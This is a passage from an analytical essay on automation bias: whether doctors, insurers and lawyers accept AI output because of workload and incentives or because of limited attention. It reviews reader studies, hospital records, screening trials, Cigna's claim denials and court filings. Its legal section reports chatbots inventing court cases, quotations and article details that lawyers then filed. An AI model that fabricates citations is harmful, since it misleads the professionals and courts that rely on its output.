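Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful advice using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. Advice was harmful if a participant's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side after the AI gave an estimate on that side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI moved a participant from the wrong side to the correct one.

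| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

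The countdown made no difference to how often a wrong AI overturned a correct judgement. This is the most direct evidence from doctors against the idea that they follow wrong AI because they are short of time. But there were only 19 cases. By a simple calculation that treats the assessments as independent, the time limit could still raise the true rate by about four percentage points, an increase of more than half.

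When a wrong AI overturned a judgement, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the time limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, so a gap of this size could well be due to chance.

The evidence that people relied more on the AI under the limit is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far someone moved from her own estimate towards the AI's:

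reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

If a pathologist estimates 20% alone, sees that the AI has put 40%, and settles on 28%, she has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the AI, so her reliance is 0.4. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the limit, which was statistically significant. The change is small in practice, since it would move a pathologist's final estimate by about one more point when she and the AI are 20 points apart.

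Relying on the AI about half the time, or moving about halfway toward its estimate, isn't necessarily a bias. When two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, averaging them is the best one can do, and the AI did make the participants more accurate overall. They also switched sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 assessments, so they were far from following it blindly.

The 7% is also a share of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was on the right side or the expert was wrong to begin with, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors got past the experts. If the AI had been on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, and the experts alone had been right about those images 80% of the time, there would have been 112 chances to overturn a correct judgement. The 38 cases would be about a third of those, much as in Pesapane's experiment. Some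 of the 38 might also have happened without any AI, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes land on different sides of 25%. A group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many.

A countdown also probably doesn't resemble a quota. Pathologists usually estimate tumour cells at a glance, so ten seconds may not have hurried them much, and without AI the limit raised their average error by less than two points. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a hospital comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one. That pressure also lasts all day. The volunteers may have worked less diligently than usual even without the countdown, in which case their work was hurried in both conditions.

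Removing the time limit didn't reduce the number of overturned judgements at all, which needs explaining if lack of time is the main cause. If the employer gives a pathologist another minute, she may use it to look again at the AI's answer and find it persuasive.

### Radiologists who trusted the AI too little

A defender of the incentive account can still object that doctors in reader studies don't care enough about the result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to answering this. They hired 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The hired radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had written the reports when those patients were in hospital.

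This suggests they took the work seriously. It isn't conclusive, because they had less at stake than the Stanford radiologists but may also have had less time pressure, and these differences could cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some participants a chance of a $120 bonus, and greater accuracy raised that chance. The offer made no significant difference to the results. Most participants earned a fee per case, as many radiologists do in ordinary work, so this experiment kept one of the incentives that other experiments removed.

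The AI gave a probability that each of several conditions was present. The radiologists sometimes saw these probabilities, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both or neither. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their assessments on average. They hadn't ignored the AI, because the gap between their estimates and its predictions shrank by 18% when the predictions were shown. They also took about 4% longer with the AI, so they weren't using it to save effort.

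Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own view (d). The radiologists' estimated d was 0.88, so they gave their own view nearly its full weight. Their estimated b was 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

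Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid in the lung, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI makes a prediction that is four times as likely when there is fluid as when there is not. If this evidence is independent of hers, her odds should rise to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate only to about 30%.

If this had been the only mistake, the AI would still have helped, because adjusting too little in the right direction is better than not adjusting at all. But the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has both worried a radiologist and raised the AI's prediction, she has already accounted for much of the information in that prediction and should count only what it adds.

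The AI's prediction may even be a reason to lower her estimate. Suppose the AI usually gives a much higher prediction for scans that look to her like this one. A middling prediction is then mildly reassuring. If, given what she has already seen, that prediction is half as likely with fluid as without, she should lower her estimate from 20% to about 11%. Instead she takes the AI's number at face value, compares it with how common the condition is in general, and raises her estimate to 30%.

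The radiologists' reports fit this pattern. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Uncertain AI predictions made their assessments worse, while confident predictions that a condition was absent made them better. These effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models, and the one with both mistakes fitted the data best, although they hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

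Either way, this is an error of belief. The radiologists looked at the scan, saw the AI's prediction and spent slightly more time than usual, but still combined the two badly. A larger bonus gives a doctor a reason to think harder, but no information about how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. Short training doesn't seem to provide that information either, since the participants had seen the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output before they began.

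Radiologists can give AI too little weight, as they did in this experiment, and still follow many of its mistakes, as they did in the others. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI in 90, and their errors are unrelated. In 18 cases only the AI is right, and in eight only the doctor is. If she defers to the AI in half of each group, she is right in 85 cases. She has followed the AI's mistakes in four of the eight cases she would have got right alone, which looks like serious automation bias. Yet she would have been right in 90 cases if she had always deferred.

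The share of AI errors that doctors accept therefore can't show, by itself, that they trust the AI too much. We also need to know how much trust would have been right, as Moray argued about the complacency experiments. Almost any trust was too much in Taib's test set, where an unmarked scan was no safer than a marked one, but more trust would have been better in Agarwal's. Pesapane notes in his commentary that a week after the journal *Radiology* published Taib's results, it published another study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

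The form of the AI's output probably matters too. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for each condition and had to decide how to use it. Taib's readers saw marks on some scans and nothing on others, and a missing mark is easier to overlook than a number. So doctors might give too little weight to an AI's findings and still miss abnormalities it fails to flag.

Cardiologists have also disregarded very good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists reading heart ultrasounds without AI misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases of this dangerous valve narrowing. The AI identified every case that independent reviewers had confirmed as severe. Its advice made the cardiologists work faster and agree with one another more, but their pattern of diagnoses changed little, especially among the most experienced.

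More experienced doctors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions in Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in Rosbach's. The cardiologists' results show that this can also be a drawback. A hospital that had only senior staff check the AI might let through fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct answers.

Agarwal and colleagues go further, concluding that the radiologists combined the evidence so badly that most patients in their data would do best with either the AI alone or a radiologist who never sees its prediction, depending on how confident the AI is. Few cases should go to a radiologist assisted by AI, although hospitals mostly use these tools that way. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

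## Hospital and insurer records on workload, pay and agreement with AI

Unlike reader studies, hospital and insurer records cover ordinary work, sometimes hundreds of thousands of cases. If institutions cause most rubber-stamping, reviewers should do worse where volume is higher, where pay rewards speed, or where procedures discourage checking. Some records fit that prediction, but they are hard to interpret because nobody assigns busy shifts at random and the records rarely show which answers were right.

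### Agreement with an AI that looks for lung clots

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, kills more than 30% of untreated patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI tool that looks for these clots on chest CT scans in a US health system. If it detects a possible clot, the tool moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. Eight sites adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022, and the records contain both the AI's answer and the radiologist's for 53,880 scans.

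Radiologists agreed on average with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so a radiologist who ignored the AI would also agree with most of its negative results, and the 97% isn't enough to show rubber-stamping. Published tests suggest that such tools find 88% of clots on average, so the AI would miss about 12 clots in every 1,000 scans. Radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't reported in about 16 of every 1,000 scans, which they wouldn't have done if they had signed every negative scan unread. Some of these diagnoses were probably false alarms, and nobody knows how many clots both the AI and the radiologist missed.

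Radiologists' agreement with the AI's positive results doesn't prove that they deferred to it either. For the typical radiologist, nearly every alert arrived after she had opened the scan, so she may have seen the clot before the alert came.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive results in the first year and about 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the decline could reflect either learning or automation bias.

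Radiologists may reject fewer of an AI's findings because they have become better at judging them or because they have stopped looking closely, as two hypothetical hospitals show. In the first, 88 of every 100 scans that the AI flags really show a clot. The radiologists initially reject the 12 false alarms and 18 of the real clots. After learning from their patients' outcomes, they reject only the 12 false alarms. In the second hospital, only 70 of every 100 flagged scans show a clot. The radiologists initially reject all 30 false alarms, but later stop looking closely and accept 18 of them. Both hospitals record a fall in rejections from 30% to 12%. For every 100 flagged scans, the first hospital now treats 18 more patients with clots, while the second gives 18 patients blood thinners they don't need.

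Knowing the AI's true accuracy at these sites would help to tell the two apart, but the published averages clearly don't apply. On average, such tools wrongly flag 14% of clot-free scans. At that rate, this AI would have raised false alarms on more than 12% of all scans, but it flagged fewer than 11% in total.

Growing deference could have an institutional cause. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that radiologists may accept more alerts to protect themselves against liability for a missed clot. This response to incentives would look the same in the records as a lapse of attention.

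In both invented hospitals, radiologists end up diagnosing more clots. At the real sites, accepting 18 more of every 100 alerts should have added about 19 diagnoses per 1,000 scans. Yet radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards, with no obvious change in the monthly rate. That rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide the expected rise. The AI may also have begun to raise fewer false alarms, in which case rejections would fall even if the radiologists behaved as before. The mix of sites changed too, because several joined a year or more after the first, and the published average gives each site equal weight.

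Diagnoses did rise at another US academic hospital that adopted a similar tool. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found clots in 13.3% of scans before the tool and 16.2% after it. The difference is too large to be chance, but a larger share of the later patients were already in hospital, and the later period included the pandemic, when Covid infections caused more clots. The tool's effect on speed depended on how busy the department was. Reports on scans with clots came 22 minutes sooner during working hours, when scans arrived about every two minutes, but not significantly sooner at other times.

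Repeat scans give some evidence of whether the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study were right to reject AI alerts. The percentages given imply that 26 patients with rejected alerts had another scan within 30 days. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on nine of the second scans, and the AI agreed on eight of those. Some of the original rejections may therefore have been mistakes, which would leave room for learning. However, fewer than 4% of all patients had a second scan within 30 days, and those who did were presumably rescanned because something still worried their doctors. A clot can also form between two scans.

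### Workload and attention in the same records

If tired radiologists defer more to AI, they should reject fewer of its positive results at night. They rejected 18.5% during day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. This decline fits the prediction, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists rejected slightly more positive results at weekends than on weekdays. A larger share of night scans came from emergency departments, and different radiologists may work nights, so even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of fatigue.

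The average radiologist read 10.4 scans for suspected lung clots a month with the AI, up from 5.3 before it. That was still only about one every three days, and the figures don't measure total workload because they leave out all other scans. A smaller group of radiologists may have specialised in these scans. The radiologists who read the most accepted 83.7% of the AI's positive results, and those who read the fewest accepted 84.1%, so there is no sign that familiarity or volume increased deference. The comparison is weak, though, because the 44 radiologists in the lowest group read only 300 scans between them.

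Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that the AI may have improved productivity without harming patients, because they found that diagnosis took about as long as before and mortality was roughly unchanged. But they measured the time from ordering a scan to diagnosing it, which is mostly waiting and so is a poor measure of how long anyone looked at the scan. Deaths within 30 days also rose from 4.3% of patients to 5.1%, which is more than chance would explain. The AI may not be the cause, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, which also included the pandemic.

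The records also include how often radiologists moved the cursor over the picture in an alert before signing the report, which is a rough measure of their attention to the AI. The table divides 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure.

| Group | Average share of alerts hovered over | Positive AI results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second quarter | 17.8% | 12.3% |
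| Third quarter | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 19.2% |

The group that hovered least rejected about as many alerts as the group that hovered most. It should have rejected the fewest if people accept AI answers because they don't look at the evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered least bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the alerts closely and found reasons to reject them. The third group may have used the AI mainly for confirmation.

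These are guesses about motives based on cursor position. A radiologist can study the whole scan without hovering over the alert, and one who already disagrees may hover to find out what the AI detected, in which case the disagreement causes the attention rather than the reverse.

Within the same health system, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others rejected almost none. This suggests that pay and policy don't fully determine how often they agree with the AI. But many of these radiologists saw only a handful of alerts, so some of the variation is due to chance.

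### Busy shifts and fast readers

More direct hospital evidence on workload comes from studies of errors in general, which don't separate out cases read with AI. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined 643 errors that specialists in brain and spine scans made at a US academic hospital between 2014 and 2020, and compared the error rate with the number of scans the radiologist had read in that shift.

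| Scans read in the shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

There were few shifts of 91 scans or more, so the lower rate in the last row may be chance. On the quietest shifts, with 19 scans or fewer, the rate was 1.34 per 1,000. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 scans, and estimate that a limit of 19 could cut errors by 57%. But the drop in their own figures, from 2.36 per 1,000 overall to 1.34, is 43%. So even if volume caused the whole difference, limiting every shift to 19 scans would leave 57% of the errors.

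Ivanovic and colleagues didn't adjust the comparison for how complicated the scans were or for shift length, which ranged from six to 12 hours. Busy shifts probably contained more simple scans, in which case the true effect of volume is larger than it appears. But they also chose the cut-off points that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences.

The records also omit most errors. The hospital learned of an error only when a radiologist amended a report or a colleague rechecked one of three randomly chosen scans at the start of a clinical duty. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a typical major error rate in radiology of 2% to 6%, roughly 10 to 25 times the rate they recorded. If colleagues were more likely to reopen scans from busy days, the records would show more errors on those days even if radiologists were equally accurate.

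An earlier analysis of the same hospital's data, which Medical Xpress (2023) describes, found that errors were more common on busier shifts, at weekends, and when the radiologist had spent longer on the scan. The extra time presumably didn't cause those errors, since difficult scans take longer to read and produce more mistakes. The same problem affects any attempt to judge radiologists' care by their reading time. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with errors and 25.0 minutes on those without. The comparison included only 27 CT scans, too few to detect a modest effect, and harder cases could have hidden any harm from haste.

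Setting radiologists' reading speed in an experiment avoids some of this difficulty. When five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at about twice their usual speed, they missed something major in 16 of 60 cases, compared with 6 of 60 at their normal pace. One of the five did no worse when hurrying. The experiment was tiny, but it supports the natural interpretation of the hospital records, that speed causes errors beyond some point.

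Differences between day and night work are smaller. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. Staffing may matter as much as the time of day. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected junior doctors' emergency reports slightly less often at night, although that difference could be due to chance. The junior doctors produced about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, and their hospital gave them a full day of rest before each night shift.

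### The case against fixed limits

Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read no more than six CT or MRI scans an hour, and its Japanese counterpart recommended four in 2022. The American College of Radiology has no such limit. Over a nine-hour shift, the Japanese figure would allow 36 scans and the British one 54, both well above the 26 that Ivanovic and colleagues propose.

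Opponents of mandatory workload limits accept that too much work causes errors, but argue that nobody knows how much is too much. The threshold probably varies with the scan and the radiologist. A trained reader can spot an obvious tumour on a chest X-ray in a quarter of a second, but may miss a subtle one however long she looks. In one group of 32 trainees, most made more errors at night than during the day, but 10 made fewer.

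Simple measures of speed can also mislead. A US radiologist in private practice may have to read the equivalent of 34 abdominal CT scans a day, which allows nearly ten minutes per scan. With almost 700 images in each scan, that is less than a second per image, but radiologists scroll through the images much as one watches a film.

Limits also have side effects. If the number of scans stays the same and each radiologist reads more slowly, either the working day gets longer or patients wait longer. Radiologists who have to keep looking may convince themselves they see findings that aren't there. In one study of trainees, observations made late in a search were more likely to be false alarms than real findings.

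Opponents point to the 80-hour weekly limit for US trainee doctors as a warning. Bertrand Bell, who led the New York commission behind it, later wrote that he had worked out the number informally on his porch. Trainees slept better under the limit, but a review of the research found no consistent benefit to patients.

These are good reasons not to write a number into law, but weaker reasons for a hospital to leave workloads unchanged, since a shift of 80 scans may be unsafe even though the threshold is uncertain. A hospital could resolve most of the doubts about Ivanovic's comparison by randomly assigning lighter shifts and having other radiologists recheck the same share of scans from every shift. If it uses an AI, it could also count how many of the AI's errors radiologists missed on light and heavy shifts. That count is needed to test the incentive account.

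### Long sessions in English breast screening

Breast screening provides a much larger test of one part of the attention account, the vigilance decrement. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The two readers work through mammograms in batches of about 35 women. If attention fades during a batch and both follow the same order, they will be least alert for the same women. If the second reader starts from the other end, at least one of them should be fresh for each woman.

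Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 screening centres (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). For each batch, software randomly decided whether the second reader would see the mammograms in the same order as the first reader or in reverse. The trial covered 1.2 million women, and readers detected cancer in 0.88% of them when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched. Readers disagreed about equally often, in 3.43% and 3.48% of cases, so there was little sign that they were alert at different times.

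This trial is the only hospital evidence here that can rule out differences in case mix as an explanation, because it was randomised. It was also large enough to show that the benefit its designers had hoped for, five extra cancers detected per 10,000 women, is unlikely. But the second reader wasn't always independent. Only 16 of the centres used a system designed to hide the first reader's decision, and a second reader who sees that decision may follow it, much as a radiologist may follow AI. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, the result applies only to programmes with two readers, which are rare in the United States.

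The batches were also short. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to track readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They found no significant fall in cancer detection. Readers sped up from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, which mostly spared healthy women unnecessary worry.

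Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that laboratory research on vigilance wrongly predicted what happens in this kind of work. That is fair for large declines, but their estimate doesn't exclude a moderate one. It implies that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by about 4% over 100 women and 8% over 200. The margin of error over 200 women runs from a slight rise to a fall of about a fifth.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English and Norwegian results therefore differ less than the headlines suggest. The Norwegian study was observational, and radiologists may have left difficult cases for later. The English researchers could check for this, and found the same drop in recalls whichever end of the batch the reader started from.

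In both countries, readers seem to have kept their ability to recognise cancer but searched faster and required more evidence before recalling someone, as laboratory volunteers often do during long monitoring tasks. The change did less harm here, perhaps because the readers had been recalling women on very slight evidence, so the scans they stopped flagging rarely showed cancer.

The working conditions could also explain why attention didn't decline. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader finishes, unlike a submarine on a wartime radar display. English readers also chose when to take breaks, read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and had their results audited. Part of the seemingly fixed limit on attention in the laboratory may therefore disappear when employers let people control their pace. But readers who felt tired could stop, so the longest sessions came from those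 who felt able to continue. The researchers found the same changes in recall and speed when they looked only at sessions of a given minimum length, but that can't show how the readers who stopped would have done had they continued.

The results also do not refute the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Cancer was rare throughout each session, affecting fewer than one woman in a hundred, so the effect could have raised the miss rate for the whole session without readers getting worse as it went on.

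### Two countries and a fee for using software

In 2003, Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues found that US radiologists recalled about twice as many women for further tests after mammograms as British radiologists did, although the two countries detected cancer at similar rates. The trial report by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cites later figures showing an even larger gap in false alarms, which affected 9.3% of US women and 3.3% of British women at each screening.

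If readers in the two countries are about equally good at recognising cancer, they differ mainly in how much evidence they want before they act, and institutions could influence that. US radiologists face more pressure from malpractice suits, and their practices may earn money from the extra tests. British radiologists work in a national programme that sets targets for recall rates, and their screening centres have to fit the extra tests into a fixed budget.

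But pay is only one of many differences between the two systems. British women are screened every three years and US women more often, so a British reader sees cancers that have had longer to grow. Two people read each British scan, and British readers have to read far more mammograms a year than US rules require. The figures show how readings differ between the systems, but not how US radiologists would behave on a British salary or whether readers checked anything before signing.

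In the early 2000s, Medicare began to pay extra when a practice used computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues reported in 2015 that it hadn't made readings more accurate. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

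That last result fits automation bias in real patient care, because comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, though not differences between the women or clinics where they used the software. It also provides little evidence about how pay affects checking. Medicare paid the same supplement whether the radiologist studied every mark or ignored them all, so the money rewarded buying and running the software. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) makes a similar point about newer tools, arguing that financial logic, not diagnostic yield, determines which AI enters practice first. It is an opinion piece, and its lead author works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment.

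An insurer that cut its fee per scan might get less careful reading, even though the acceptance rule predicts more checking when each scan pays less. *Radiologist burnout* reports that falling payments have put radiologists under pressure to read more scans to maintain their income. The best evidence would come from practices that used the same AI on similar patients and changed only how they paid radiologists.

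### Denying insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

The institution's role is clearest in a case from health insurance. Drawing on internal company documents, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Their article appears in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

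At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours of its doctors' time. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 15 doctors for those two months. The doctors never opened the files, which is enough to explain why they found few errors, without appealing to limits of attention. Better displays, training or vigilance would not have helped unless Cigna also gave its doctors time to read.

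According to the lawsuit, as reported by Healthcare Dive, the software, called PxDx, flags claims where the patient's diagnosis doesn't match the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that condition. Cigna says the software doesn't use AI. The distinction matters little for rubber-stamping, since a doctor can approve a list of mismatches unread as easily as an AI's draft. But the comparison with radiology is limited, because confirming a mismatch takes no skill. The doctor would contribute by noticing when a particular patient is an exception, and she needs the file to do that.

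An insurer saves money on a wrongful denial that the patient doesn't contest, whereas a hospital gains little from a wrong diagnosis. The insurer resembles the firm in Fahn's model that decides careful work isn't worth paying for, except that the insurer may also profit from careless work.

The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports the lawsuit's claim that Cigna reversed about 80% of the denials that customers appealed. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. It could still be high, because many people with good grounds never appeal. The 1.2-second average comes from documents that journalists selected, and doctors could have examined a minority of the claims properly even with an average that low.

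Cigna disputes the account. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. One plaintiff withdrew her suit, but a proposed class action in California has continued. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes a ruling partly in Cigna's favor. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that on March 31, 2025, the federal court allowed the case to go ahead. In that ruling, the court did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the claims as its policies promised.

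## Court records and jury experiments on legal liability

Cigna's doctors risked little personally when they denied a claim without opening the file, but a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief risks more. If the brief cites a court decision that doesn't exist, her opponent has a strong incentive to point it out, and the judge can fine her or suspend her from practice. She could also have caught the mistake easily with free tools from Free Law Project, a US non-profit, which check citations against more than 18 million in its records, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

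Lawyers still file invented citations, which is hard to explain under either account. The incentive account predicts that people will do a quick check when skipping it could damage their reputation. The attention account doesn't easily explain how anyone could search for a nonexistent case and not notice that it's missing.

### Who files invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, Hicks reports. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries that involved self-represented people and 587 that involved lawyers. The US cases involving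 lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Only the lawyers' cases bear on professional checking, because people who represent themselves have no legal training and no licence to lose. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 lawyers' cases from US courts between June 2023 and October 2025 and traced them to 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 90% were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms of two to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

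This fits the incentive account, since a solo lawyer has no junior colleague to look up citations and loses time on other cases if she does it herself. But small practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if everyone were equally careless. If they produced 75% of all court filings, their 90% of the cases would mean they were caught three times as often per filing as larger firms. If they produced 90% of filings, the two rates would be equal. Nobody has published their actual share of filings alongside these cases.

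Pfefferkorn also found that 64 of the 114 filings came from the plaintiff's side and 35 from the defendant's. The incentive account predicts this pattern, because many US plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings and aren't paid for an extra hour of checking, whereas defence lawyers more often bill by the hour. The evidence is weak, though, because the records don't show how each lawyer charged, and the difference may arise because plaintiffs' firms are smaller.

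Large firms with enough staff to check their filings have also submitted AI errors. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Latham & Watkins, which was defending the AI company Anthropic in a copyright suit, used Anthropic's own chatbot to format a reference to a real journal article and filed it with an invented title and authors. Pfefferkorn's sample omits the Latham case because she left out entries about expert witnesses.

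Some of the mistakes at these firms were harder to catch. Several of Sullivan & Cromwell's were made-up passages attributed to real cases, and the article Latham cited existed, so someone who only confirmed that the sources were real would have missed these mistakes. Two firms are too few to show a pattern, but it would make sense if large firms usually confirmed that sources existed and sometimes skipped the slower work of comparing the filing with them.

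### The reasons lawyers gave

Judges who suspect that a citation is invented usually order the lawyer to explain it. The news site 404 Media collected these explanations from court records and published a selection in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The lawyers mostly cite time pressure, delegation, ignorance of what chatbots do, or failure to check.

A lawyer in Indiana blamed a three-day deadline. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection had failed while they were assembling 1,500 pages of exhibits due by midnight. Such pressures feature prominently in the incentive account, although courts rather than employers set these deadlines.

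404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a paralegal to draft the brief, then read it and filed it without looking up the cases it cited. He said he hadn't known that any of it came from AI. A Texas lawyer said the same about a law clerk's draft. If they were telling the truth, this isn't automation bias, because they were relying on a person. But looking up the citations would have exposed the invented ones either way.

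Other lawyers said they hadn't known that AI invents cases. An appeals court in California fined one of them $10,000 for filing a brief in which nearly all the quotations were made up. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), many lawyers in the early cases gave this explanation or said they had mistaken the chatbot for something like Westlaw, a standard database of real decisions.

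Ignorance matters to the dispute because incentives don't work on people who are unaware of the risk. A lawyer who believes that the AI never invents cases won't check its citations, however large the fine. She needs a warning, which costs much less than a higher penalty.

The remaining lawyers offered little explanation for the failure. One in South Carolina cited haste and naivety. One in New York had read her clerk's draft but not checked the citations, and thought her husband's recent death had affected her concentration. One in Washington, DC, had ignored a warning from the research tool to double-check its output.

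The categories overlap. The Indiana lawyer was short of time, so he delegated the brief and then didn't review it carefully. Almost all of these lawyers failed to check, and they blamed deadlines, assistants and misunderstandings. But they were speaking to a judge who was deciding how to punish them, and overwork and ignorance sound better than laziness. A lawyer who had calculated that checking wasn't worth her time would be unlikely to admit it. Matthew Lee, an English barrister who tracks British cases, also concludes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that there is no single explanation, and he adds that some cases involve deliberate deceit.

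Lawyers who cite nonexistent cases again after being caught are harder to explain. In a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation. While the matter was still pending, he tried to file a third document that cited another nonexistent case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

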